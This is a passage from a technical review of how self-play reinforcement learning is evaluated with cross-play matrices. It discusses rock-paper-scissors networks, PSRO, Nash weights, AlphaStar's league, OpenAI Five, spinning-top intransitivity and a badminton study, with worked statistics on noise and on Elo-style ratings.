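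This test compares only the final robots, so it ranks the methods without measuring progress over time. The evidence for progress still comes from matches against opponents in the same run. A study could do both by playing robots from every phase against the champions of other runs, as Miconi and Channon did with their sampled creatures.

A high average can also hide a weakness that one opponent exploits. The fifth and sixth Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods. The eighth was also effective in general, but one Generalist prey could neutralise it by moving back and forth, which made the predator spin on the spot. The two robots came from different runs, so neither had trained against the other.

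## Repeated rock-paper-scissors with neural networks: comparing self-play methods by their matrices

In self-play, a neural network trains against versions of itself, and its designer has to decide how far back in training those versions should go. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) trained networks in five ways and drew a cross-play matrix for each. Their study is an early systematic use of the matrix in deep reinforcement learning.

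### The game and the training methods

Each match was ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors between players that could remember only the last three rounds. The player with more points won the match, and ties were broken at random. Over ten rounds, a player can notice and exploit a pattern in its opponent's moves, which is impossible in a single round. The game is therefore highly cyclic but not completely so, because a network can get better at exploiting opponents as well as switch from rock to paper.

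All the networks learned by proximal policy optimization, a standard method that changes a network's behaviour in small steps. Only the choice of opponents differed:

| Method | Opponents during training |
|---|---|
| Latest only | An identical copy of the current network |
| Full history | Any past version, with equal chances |
| Half history | Any version from the later half of the run so far |
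| Recency-weighted | Any past version, with chances that fall steeply with age |
| Policy-space response oracles | A mixture of stored versions, computed from their matrix |

The study introduced the recency-weighted method to try to correct a bias in full-history training, where the learner plays old versions more often because they are available for longer. Over 500 games with one new version per game, it plays the first version about seven times on average and version 250 less than once. Hernandez and colleagues worried that the learner would spend too much time on early, nearly random opponents, so they divided each version's weight by the square of its age. This correction is so drastic that, in a long run, about 61% of the games are against the latest stored version and 83% against the latest three, which is much closer to latest-only training than to full history.

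Compromises of this kind are still in use. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the learner plays the latest checkpoint with a fixed probability and otherwise plays an earlier one chosen uniformly at random. AlphaStar's StarCraft II agents instead played more often against past opponents that they still lost to.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in the same paper as their joint policy correlation matrix. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, here a frozen network. The method uses the matrix during training:

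1. Start with one policy that plays at random.
2. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from a mixture of the stored policies.
3. Store the new policy and play it against the others to fill in its row and column of the matrix.
4. Compute a new mixture from the matrix and return to step 2.

Any rule can set the weights in the mixture of stored policies. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives one form of latest-only training, and weighting all the policies equally gives full-history training. Hernandez and colleagues used a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture that no stored policy beats on average.

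If the first policy plays rock, the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the new mixture is all paper. The best response to paper is scissors. The store now holds all three moves, and the mixture gives each a third, which nothing can beat. Training against only the latest policy also goes from rock to paper to scissors, but then it returns to rock.

Training against the full history does not stop the cycle in this simple game either. If the learner always plays the best response to its whole past, and keeps its current move when another is equally good, it plays rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and paper 12 times. Its long-run average approaches a third of each move, but it never stops cycling between them.

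PSRO also needs a rule for when a new policy is good enough to store. Hernandez and colleagues required it to win 72% of 50 games against the mixture. The first opponent is an untrained network, which they argue probably plays almost at random, and no policy can win more than half of its games against a random player except by luck. A policy has about an 18% chance of winning at least 60% of 30 such games, but only about a 1 in 34,000 chance of winning at least 85%. In trial runs of about 12,000 games, PSRO stored 332 policies and took more than two days under the 60% rule, but never stored a second policy under the 85% rule.

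### The five matrices

Each run lasted 12,800 games and produced 100 checkpoints. Every pair of checkpoints then played 30 games, for a total of 148,500 games per matrix, more than eleven times as many as the training run. Even so, the standard error of an evenly matched cell is about 9 percentage points, so a single win rate of 60% is weak evidence of a real advantage. Patterns across many cells are more reliable. Each method had only one run, although Hernandez and colleagues describe the behaviour as representative of many runs.

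With latest-only training, checkpoints tended to beat their immediate predecessors. Against more distant checkpoints, both earlier and later, almost all of them alternated between winning and losing, as expected from cycling. The recency-weighted matrix looked similar, which is unsurprising because that method trains mostly against the last few versions.

The half-history matrix showed how far back the training opponents reached. Checkpoint 80, for example, trained against versions from about 40 to 79. Checkpoints like it tended to beat opponents inside this window and lose to those just outside it, because they had forgotten how to beat opponents they no longer trained against. Checkpoint 80 would therefore tend to lose to checkpoint 38, while checkpoint 50, whose window began at about 25, would tend to beat it. The win rates were also more extreme than with full history, which Hernandez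 and colleagues attribute to overfitting to a smaller set of opponents.

Full history came closest to the ideal triangle. Most checkpoints beat most of their predecessors and lost to their successors. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the method suits cyclic games, given enough computing time. The matrix supports part of this claim, because the network did not simply cycle during these 12,800 games. But the opponents below the diagonal were also training opponents, as with the hall-of-fame robots of 1998, so the result mainly shows that the network learned to beat the opponents it trained against.

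The PSRO matrix also showed an upward trend, but checkpoints after the 37th lost to those from 20 to 26, and the losses grew worse later in the run. These losses span a block of 441 cells, far too many for noise in individual cells to explain. Hernandez and colleagues consider the pattern a sign of forgetting.

The evidence that PSRO failed is weaker. A new policy has to beat the mixture, but it can do that while losing to some of the policies in it. For example, it could reach a 72% win rate by winning every game against 72% of the mixture and losing every game against the rest. PSRO also produces a final mixture, whereas the matrix tests snapshots of the network in training. Playing the final mixture against all 100 checkpoints would be a fairer test.

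The Nash mixture may have contributed to the losses. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium may not work against strategies the equilibrium leaves out. Their own versions therefore gave every stored policy a minimum chance of selection, so the learner kept playing against all of them.

### Nash weights over checkpoints

Above each matrix, Hernandez and colleagues plotted a weight for every checkpoint. The weights are the equilibrium mixture of a game in which two players each pick a checkpoint, and a player's payoff is their checkpoint's win rate against the other's, minus one half. No checkpoint wins more than half its games against opponents drawn according to these weights.

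Take three checkpoints that form a cycle, where 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3, every time. With weights p₁, p₂ and p₃, their payoffs against the mixture are:

- checkpoint 1: (p₃ − p₂) / 2
- checkpoint 2: (p₁ − p₃) / 2
- checkpoint 3: (p₂ − p₁) / 2

None of these can be positive, so p₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ p₃. The three weights are therefore equal, at one third each.

In a ladder, checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1, and checkpoint 3 beats both. Checkpoint 3's payoff is (p₁ + p₂) / 2, which is positive unless p₁ and p₂ are both zero. All the weight therefore goes to checkpoint 3. The same happens if each checkpoint wins only 55% of its games against earlier ones, so the weights do not show how large the improvement was.

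Some matrices have several equilibria. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed choosing the one that spreads the weight most evenly, which is always unique. This helps when a run contains many near-copies of one strategy. If rock, paper and scissors each have a third of the weight and someone adds a second scissors player, the two scissors players get a sixth each and the others keep their thirds. An ordinary average would make rock look better because it has more scissors players to beat. The Master Fitness used for the robots has this weakness.

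For the three six-checkpoint runs at the start of this report, the weights are:

| Run | Nash weights |
|---|---|
| Cycling | One sixth on each checkpoint |
| Steady improvement | All on checkpoint 6 |
| Forgetting | One third each on checkpoints 2, 5 and 6 |

Weight on old checkpoints is thus evidence against steady improvement, but it does not distinguish cycling from forgetting, because the forgetting run also contains circles of wins. The weights also do not measure how cyclic a matrix is. To measure that, researchers can split the matrix into a rating part and a cyclic part.

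In the latest-only run, many checkpoints shared the highest weight, about 3%, so at least 33 checkpoints must have had some weight. With full history, the weight was concentrated on the latest checkpoints, no matter where in the run one stopped.

In the PSRO run, the 34th checkpoint had the largest weight. Hernandez and colleagues warn that this does not mean the 66 later ones are weaker. If the run had ended at checkpoint 92, that checkpoint would have had the largest weight, about 3%. Adding the last eight checkpoints reduced its weight to about 1%. A new checkpoint can reduce an older one's weight by beating it, but also by resembling it or by changing which other opponents matter.

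Small errors can have the same effect. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the equilibrium can jump when the matrix changes only slightly. In a matrix of two evenly matched checkpoints, for example, each gets half the weight, but the slightest advantage for one gives it all the weight. With only 30 games per cell, many nearly even pairings will fall on the wrong side of 50% by chance. The broad distribution of weight is therefore more informative than which checkpoint gets the most. A simple check is to recompute the weights many times from simulated results with the same amount of noise.

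### A map of behaviour

The matrix records who beat whom but not how they played. To see which strategies the networks used, Hernandez and colleagues also mapped the training games with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together in a two-dimensional plot. Each point represented the sequence of states in one game. For reference, they added games in which a rock, paper or scissors player met a random opponent, and these formed three labelled clusters. The researchers then divided each run of 10,000 games into 20 periods, found the median position in each, and joined the medians with arrows.

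With latest-only and recency-weighted training, the arrows repeatedly returned to areas they had left. This return to similar play supports interpreting the matrices as cycling. With full history, the path moved through the clusters one by one, from rock to paper, and seemed less likely to return. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that rock-playing versions gradually accumulated among the past opponents until paper became the better choice.

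The map cannot explain particular rows of the matrix, because the networks on the map came from separate training runs with a step size 30 times as large. A point's position depends on both players' moves, so a network could seem to change strategy when only its opponent had changed. Each arrow joins the medians of 500 games, so the path could miss a cycle that lasts only a few hundred games.

### Comparing whole populations

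The five matrices compare checkpoints within a run. To compare the methods, Hernandez and colleagues played the checkpoints of the latest-only run against those of each of the other runs. Each side could choose the best mixture of its own checkpoints, and the value of the resulting game measured which population was stronger. The value ended near zero for every method. Hernandez and colleagues were surprised that latest-only training did slightly better than full history and PSRO, despite its cyclic matrix.

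One suggestion is that latest-only training quickly discovers rock, paper and scissors, which can be combined into almost any strategy. Combining them works for a single round, but a mixture of checkpoints selects one player for the whole match. If that player always chooses rock, an opponent with memory can notice and switch to paper.

A simpler explanation for values near zero would be that the first checkpoint of every run still played almost at random. Each side could then secure about half the matches by choosing that checkpoint, and the value would be close to zero however good or bad the other checkpoints were. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally good, but it does show that a nearly ideal matrix brought no visible advantage against players from other runs.

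Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2022) added a second environment in the journal version of the study. They again found cycling in several widely used methods, but concluded that the choice of method significantly affects how well the final agents play.

### A weak sibling that was hard for tree search

A matrix can rank checkpoints clearly and still mislead about how they would do against outside opponents. In *BRExIt*, Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) trained one network with full-history self-play to create test opponents for Connect Four, and froze copies of it after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games. Each pair of checkpoints played 1,000 games, and the later one consistently beat the earlier one. The resulting matrix is the three-checkpoint ladder, with all the Nash weight on the last checkpoint.

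They then played each checkpoint against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. They measured how many simulations the program needed to win 80% of its games:

| Training games | Rank among the three checkpoints | Simulations needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Weakest | 95 |
| 400,000 | Middle | 79 |
| 600,000 | Strongest | 79 |

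The checkpoint that lost to both of the others was the hardest for tree search to beat, so the researchers labelled it "strong" and the 600,000-game checkpoint "weak" in their main experiments. They suggest that the early network's highly random play disrupted the shallow plans of tree search with few simulations. The later networks may also have learned to exploit weaknesses in earlier networks that tree search does not have.

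They did not test either explanation separately, and the reversal comes from three checkpoints of one run. The tree search was also weak, since Connect Four has seven possible opening moves and 95 simulations allow only about 14 for each. A stronger program might rank the checkpoints differently, but it would also beat all three so often that their win rates would be hard to tell apart.

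## StarCraft II: the lowest win rate against past versions

In 2019 DeepMind compared self-play methods on StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies and fight for about ten minutes. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. DeepMind's program AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports each training method's rating against outside opponents and its lowest win rate against the agent's own past versions. Plain self-play rated well against outside opponents, but its lowest win rate against past versions was poor.

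### The league of saved agents

AlphaStar began by imitating human games, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Twelve learners then started from this imitation stage and trained for 44 days. From time to time each added a frozen copy of itself to a shared pool, the league, which grew to almost 900 players. There were three types of learner:

| Learner | Number | Opponents | When it saved a copy |
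|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), forgotten opponents and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Main agents, current or past | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps |
| League exploiters | 6 | All saved players | On beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |

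The exploiters searched for weaknesses and did not have to be good all-round players, because a trick that beat the main agents was enough to make them learn a counter. Each time a copy of a main exploiter was saved, the exploiter was reset to the imitation stage to search for a new weakness. A league exploiter was reset a quarter of the time.

A "forgotten" opponent was a past main agent that the current one could no longer beat. To find such opponents, the training program kept an up-to-date table of win rates between the learners and the saved players. The cross-play matrix was therefore part of the training, as in policy-space response oracles. This arrangement required a lot of computation, and Zhang and colleagues list several later studies that modified it.

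### Ratings and lowest win rates

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents by training Protoss agents on a single map, without exploiters. These runs lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's full training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
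| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half plain self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

An Elo rating summarizes match results as a single number, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. The opponents used for the ratings were 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as building flying units early, and 40 early players from the full league. None of them came from the four runs in the table. The last column shows the lowest win rate against any past version at each point in training, averaged over time.

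Plain self-play finished 376 Elo points above fictitious self-play. By the usual Elo formula, a player with that lead wins about 90% of games. The paper prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would give 72%. Games against an equally strong opponent are informative, whereas fictitious self-play spends many games on old versions that the agent beats almost every time.

The lowest win rate against past versions was 46% under plain self-play, compared with 69% under fictitious self-play. At a typical point in the run, the self-play agent beat at least one earlier version slightly less than half the time. This is modest forgetting compared with pure rock-paper-scissors cycling, in which an agent loses every game to some earlier version.

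The mixed method had both a high rating and a high minimum win rate against past versions. Its 21-point lead over plain self-play corresponds to winning only about 53% of games. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so luck in the matches accounts for only a few points, but two training runs of the same method could differ by 21. The clearer benefit is the rise in the minimum win rate, from 46% with plain self-play to 71%.

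These minima are hard to compare with those of other studies because they depend on how often the experimenter saves a checkpoint. A steadily improving agent usually does worst against its most recent checkpoint, which plays almost as well as it does. If a checkpoint were saved every few minutes, the minimum would be close to 50% even if the agent never forgot anything. If the short runs saved checkpoints as often as the main agents did, each had only about five by the end. The comparison also covers only the early part of training, and fictitious self-play might have caught up later.

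### What an average hides

Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against nine past versions and 10% against a tenth. Its average win rate is (9 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 10 = 0.865, the same as that of an agent that wins 86.5% against each of the ten. But an opponent that learned to play like the tenth version would beat the first agent 90% of the time and the second only 13.5% of the time.

Plotting the mean and the minimum over training makes such a loss visible. For the six-checkpoint examples of cycling, steady improvement and forgetting, the two curves have these values:

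| Checkpoint | Cycling: mean | Cycling: minimum | Steady: mean | Steady: minimum | Forgetting: mean | Forgetting: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The minimum win rate drops to zero at checkpoint 3 of the cycling run and checkpoint 6 of the forgetting run. Since both cycling and forgetting can produce this drop, the experimenter should also record which opponent the minimum came from.

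The minimum has a statistical drawback. In a row of noisy results, the lowest is likely to be one in which the agent was unlucky, so the observed minimum tends to be lower than the true one. Suppose an agent really wins 70% of its games against every past version. On average, the lowest observed win rate would be:

| Number of past versions | 30 games against each | 1,000 games against each |
|---|---|---|
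| 10 | 57% | 68% |
| 100 | 48% | 66% |

With 100 past versions and 30 games each, an agent that had forgotten nothing would appear to have an even matchup with one of them. This bias grows during a run as past versions accumulate, so the curve can slope downwards even if the agent's true win rates stay the same. One remedy is to replay the worst pairing and report only the new games.

### Prioritised sampling

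Vinyals and colleagues call their method of choosing harder opponents prioritised fictitious self-play. Agent A meets past player B with probability

P(B) = f(w(A, B)) / Σ f(w(A, C)),

where w(A, B) is A's win rate against B, and the sum runs over every candidate opponent C. The function f determines which opponents A meets most often. The default is

f(w) = (1 − w)^p,

which gives zero weight to opponents that A always beats. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead use f(w) = w(1 − w), which favours opponents of about their own strength, because an agent learns little from losing nearly every game.

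For the agent with nine win rates of 0.95 and one of 0.10, the rules divide the games as follows:

| Rule | Games against the hard opponent | Games against each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 10% | 10% |
| (1 − w) | 67% | 3.7% |
| (1 − w)² | 97% | 0.3% |
| w(1 − w) | 17% | 9.2% |

If every opponent is equally likely to be chosen, the agent learns to raise its average win rate, which it can do while ignoring one rare opponent. The default rule focuses training mostly on the agent's worst matchup, and Vinyals and colleagues describe it as a smooth approximation to maximising the lowest win rate.

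Prioritised sampling remains in use. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reasons for it: agents forget how to beat past versions, and uniform sampling wastes games. Some researchers change the learning rule instead of the opponents. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), which builds on AlphaStar's league, contrasts the league approach with DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that steers learning towards a Nash equilibrium by regularising the policy.

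### Past versions as both training and test opponents

Three of the four methods trained agents against past versions, and two of those focused on the versions they beat least often. As with the robots' hall of fame, the win rates against past versions are therefore not an independent test. The ratings are better evidence of how the agents handle new opponents, and adding past versions to plain self-play made little difference to them.

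Exploiters improved the rating by much more, from 1,540 with main agents alone to 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. Some of the last gain may come from training against similar opponents, since 20 of the 57 opponents used for the rating were league exploiters from the full run.

Vinyals and colleagues report several signs of lasting progress in the full league. The main agents beat a growing share of the 17 strategy-following agents, which they had not trained against. (The figure's caption states the reverse, but its axis label and the main text support this reading.) The main exploiters became less successful, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left. The Nash weights also stayed on recent players. For example, Player 40 entered the mixture on day 20 and had dropped out five days later.

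The researchers also counted circles of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million circles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. These raw counts exaggerate the difference, because most of the saved players were exploiters. Judging by the training speed, the main agents saved about 285 copies, which form 3.8 million groups of three. The 200 circles are about 0.005% of those groups, while the 3 million are about 2.5% of all groups in the league. Even so, circles were several hundred times rarer among main agents.

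The games against people are the most independent evidence, although the opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, relied on past versions much less. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe a ten-month training run in which the program played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. They used the older versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against varied opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its predecessor.

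Every past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the program drew it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. A new version entered with the highest score in the pool. If the current agent beat version i, that version's score fell by

0.01 / (N pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions. If the agent lost, the score stayed the same.

The division by pᵢ corrects for how often each version plays. Version i comes up with probability pᵢ, and the agent beats it with probability wᵢ, so its expected loss of score per game against the pool is

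pᵢ × wᵢ × 0.01 / (N pᵢ) = 0.01 wᵢ / N.

Easier opponents' scores therefore fall faster, whatever their current chance of selection. But scores never rise, so if the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's chance of selection rises only as other versions' scores fall, which can take a long time. Suppose two versions start with equal scores in a pool of 100, and the agent always beats one and always loses to the other. After 10,000 games against the pool, the harder version is only about 2.7 times as likely to be selected as the easier one. AlphaStar could respond sooner because it kept re-estimating its win rates.

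The scores also provided a rough record of progress. Old versions soon became unlikely to be chosen as opponents when the agent was improving quickly, but the choices spread over many past versions when its improvement slowed.

Berner and colleagues rated the agent's progress against a fixed pool of reference agents, which avoids the problem of changing opponents. But a single rating can rise while one matchup gets worse. They also rated older versions of the agent under the game's final rules, although those versions had trained under earlier rules, and they acknowledge that this biased the ratings against the older versions. Checkpoint tournaments have the same problem whenever the environment changes during training.

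In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions and then played 7,257 public games. It won 99.4% of them, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in games that the human players abandoned. Its 42 losses came against 29 of the 3,193 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

### Spinning tops: where cycles are most common

The exploiters in AlphaStar's league formed many cycles of wins, while the main agents formed few. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that intransitivity depends on strength in a similar way across many games. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, whose height represents strength and whose width represents the amount of intransitivity at that strength. The shape is narrow at both ends because few strategies beat nearly everything and few lose to nearly everything. It is widest in the middle,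 where many different styles are about equally strong and counter one another.

To measure the width, they find the Nash equilibrium over the strategies and put those with positive weight in the first group. They remove this group, solve the remaining game for the second group, and continue until no strategies are left. Suppose a game has five strategies: one that beats all the others, three that play like rock, paper and scissors, and one that loses to everything. The groups have sizes 1, 3 and 1, which form a small spinning top.

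Czarnecki and colleagues applied this method to Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and small-board versions of games such as Go and Hex. They generated about 1,000 players per game from search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose. The groups were largest at medium strength in all the real games, but not in some artificial ones. In Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the groups kept growing with strength.

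They then simulated learning with a population of fixed size, repeatedly replacing its oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Almost all populations above a critical size, which varied by game, reached the strongest strategy. This supports keeping many past opponents, especially while the learner is in the wide part of the top. There is no simple way to find the top's width in advance.

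If the spinning-top picture is right, cycles should be most common in the early and middle parts of training and rarer as the agent gets stronger. They can appear soon after training starts, because the bottom of the top consists of strategies that try to lose, and an untrained network already starts above these. An agent that starts from human games, as AlphaStar did, may begin above much of the widest part. An experimenter with limited computing time should therefore save checkpoints more often early in training. Strong agents can have weaknesses too, because the top still has some width near its upper tip.

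The StarCraft data are weak evidence for this timetable, as Czarnecki and colleagues explain in a supplement. They used win rates from AlphaStar's league instead of sampling strategies themselves. The earliest players lost to almost everyone because later players had trained to beat them, and intransitivity appeared as exploiters joined the league. The shape therefore reflects both the game and how DeepMind built the league.

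A bulge can also appear because the sample contains more players at some strengths than at others. In a random model in the same paper, each player has a strength drawn from a bell curve, and each pairing adds a random advantage to one side. The largest groups occur at average strength because most players have roughly that strength. For the real games, Czarnecki and colleagues tried to cover all strengths evenly but could not guarantee it, so some of the width they measured may come from sampling.

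Later studies have found the same shape among human players. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, objected that the earlier evidence came entirely from artificial players, which may play differently from people. They analysed over a billion online chess games and found the most intransitivity at middling ratings, measured both by the sizes of Nash groups and by the number of three-way cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar result for xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most intransitivity between 0.4 and 0.6 on its rating scale.

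Sanjaya and colleagues also found that intransitivity was highest around the ratings where most chess players are, and concluded that it tends to hold players back, though this match is only a correlation. These studies compare people of different strengths, whereas a learning agent follows one path through the game's strategies and may miss most of the cycles at a given level. A more direct test would count the cycles among closely spaced checkpoints at several stages of the same training run.

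## Simulated badminton: separating cycles from noise and from differences in strength

Ding (2026), in *ShuttleArena*, trained a neural network to play simulated badminton and then played 30 of its checkpoints against each other. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but some patches of the matrix broke this order, and Ding describes them as "possible non-transitivity". Sampling noise can also produce irregular cells, as can a checkpoint that is weaker than the ones before it, so anyone counting cycles first has to separate them from these other irregularities.

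### Two mixes of training opponents

Each game is a single rally. When the network hits the shuttle, it chooses the direction, elevation and speed of the shot, and also the spot to run to while the opponent prepares a reply. Its only reward is for winning the rally. It learned by proximal policy optimization, mostly against its own earlier checkpoints, and Ding changed the mix of opponents after 3 million training steps:

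| Opponents | First 3 million steps | Next 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recent checkpoints | 95% | 20% |
| Older checkpoints, with a mild preference for newer ones | none | 70% |
| Scripted players | 5% | 10% |

The matrix comes from one run and has a checkpoint for every 0.2 million steps up to 6 million. Each cell holds the result of 200 rallies. The training program saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, so the matrix includes one in a hundred. A cycle would have to last more than 0.4 million steps to appear at its true length.

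To compare the two mixes, Ding used five random seeds and continued training beyond 3 million steps in two branches, one with the old mix and one with the new. The average rating stopped rising at around 3 million steps with the old mix, but kept rising until about 5 or 6 million with the new one.

The branches trained for the same number of steps, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference. But the share of scripted players doubled at the same time as the range of past versions widened, so the difference could come from either change or both. The second plateau is less certain than the first because the runs ended at 6 million steps, which left little time to see whether the rating would rise again.

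Ding suggests that the old mix made the network overfit to a narrow style. That is plausible, but we would also expect a flat rating if the network were cycling through strategies or had nearly stopped changing.

The matrix has a boundary near 3 million steps, and checkpoints after it beat many of those before it by wide margins. In a separate test, the 6-million-step checkpoint won 86.5% of 1,000 rallies against the 3-million-step one. The later checkpoint had practised mainly against old checkpoints, so its record against them partly reflects how well it had learned to beat familiar opponents. Its margin also depended on the simulator's settings. When Ding reduced the shuttle's air resistance by 20% without retraining either checkpoint, the later one won only 54% of rallies.

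### What 200 rallies can show

If two checkpoints are equally strong, the observed win rate over 200 rallies has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of such results fall within 7 points of 50%, the margin Ding gives for a single cell.

Thirty checkpoints form 435 pairs. If all 30 were equally strong, about 22 pairs would by chance have win rates that differed from 50% at the 5% significance level, and the earlier checkpoint would appear better in about half of them. An experimenter who searches the whole matrix for surprises therefore needs a stricter threshold than one who chose a pair in advance. A win rate has to differ from 50% by about 14 points to count as significant if the chance of any false alarm among the 435 pairs is to stay at 5%.

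A cycle is less likely to arise by chance than a single misleading result because it requires three results that fit together. If a cycle counts only when all three win rates are significantly above 50%, each at the two-sided 5% level, three equally strong checkpoints will produce one with probability 2 × 0.025³, or about 1 in 32,000. Thirty checkpoints contain 4,060 triples, so if all thirty were equally strong, the matrix would contain about 0.13 false cycles on average. False cycles are more likely when two of the results are lopsided and the third is nearly even, because then only the third has to come out wrong.

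Noise is also a poor explanation for large patches. Each cell uses separate rallies, so sampling errors scatter across the matrix instead of gathering in blocks. The average over a patch of 5 by 5 cells, which covers 5,000 rallies, has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Unless Ding's patches are small or faint, they probably reflect real differences between the checkpoints.

But a real difference is not necessarily a cycle. Suppose each checkpoint is stronger than the one before it, except that checkpoint 20 falls back to just above the level of checkpoint 14. It then loses to checkpoints 15 to 19 and beats checkpoints 1 to 14. In five cells the later checkpoint wins less than half the time, yet the checkpoints can still be ranked so that each one beats all those below it. If several neighbouring checkpoints fall back together, their losses form a patch in the matrix. Ding observes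 that the order is not perfectly monotonic and that a checkpoint can beat recent opponents while remaining vulnerable to an older style. A temporary loss of strength would explain the broken order but not the vulnerability to a particular style.

### Ratings of checkpoints

To separate a general loss of strength from a problem with particular opponents, one needs a prediction of each result from strength alone. Ding used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each checkpoint a rating ρ and predicts that i beats j with probability

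P(i beats j) = e^ρᵢ / (e^ρᵢ + e^ρⱼ).

The difference between the two ratings equals the log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)). Elo ratings use the same model but scale it so that one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. A lead of 50 points corresponds to a win rate of about 57%, and a lead of 100 points to about 64%.

The two names also refer to different ways of computing the ratings. Elo's original method updates them after each game. The winner gains and the loser loses the same number of points, which is a fixed number (often 16 or 32) multiplied by the gap between the result and the prediction. This suits human players, whose strength changes between games. Frozen checkpoints do not change, so an experimenter can fit all the results at once, and the order of the games then has no effect.

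A checkpoint's rating is much more precise than a single cell of the matrix. With 30 nearly equal checkpoints and 200 rallies per pair, the Elo difference estimated from one cell has a standard error of about 25 points. A checkpoint's rating uses all 5,800 of its rallies, so its standard error is under 5 points. These standard errors account only for luck in the rallies, not for variation between seeds, which Ding reports is considerable.

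In one of Ding's experiments, a rating difference predicted the result of a direct match well. He replaced the network's choice of where to run after a shot with a position near the centre of the court. After 6 million steps, the ordinary network had an average rating of about 1,683 over the five seeds, and the altered one about 1,429. This difference predicts that the ordinary network would win about 81% of rallies. When the two versions from the main run played 1,000 rallies against each other, the ordinary network won 79.4%.

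### Splitting a matrix into ratings and a cyclic remainder

Balduzzi and colleagues use the same idea to split a whole matrix into two parts, one that ratings explain and one that they do not:

1. Convert each win rate to log-odds. An even match gives 0, and swapping the players changes only the sign.
2. Take the average of each checkpoint's row, counting 0 for its match against itself. This average is its rating.
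3. From the log-odds of each match, subtract the difference between the two ratings. What is left is the cyclic remainder.

The following table applies this to two sets of three checkpoints. In the first set, checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1 and checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 2, each with an 80% win rate, and checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 1 with a 90% win rate. The second set is the same except that checkpoint 1 beats checkpoint 3 with an 80% win rate.

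| | 2 against 1 | 3 against 2 | 1 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranked set:** win rate | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| Difference in ratings | 1.19 | 1.19 | −2.39 |
| Remainder | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **Circular set:** win rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Difference in ratings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The ratings are −1.19, 0 and 1.19 in the ranked set. In the circular set they are all zero, which leaves everything in the remainder, and they would be useless because they would predict 50% for each match.

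The remainder is the same for each pairing going round a set of three checkpoints, which is why it is called cyclic. In a larger matrix, the remainder for i against j is the average, over every possible third checkpoint k, of the sum of the log-odds of i against j, j against k and k against i. If ratings explained every result perfectly, each sum would be zero.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains that the split is unique. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, so we can calculate the remainder's share of a matrix. It is 1.3% in the ranked set and 100% in the circular set.

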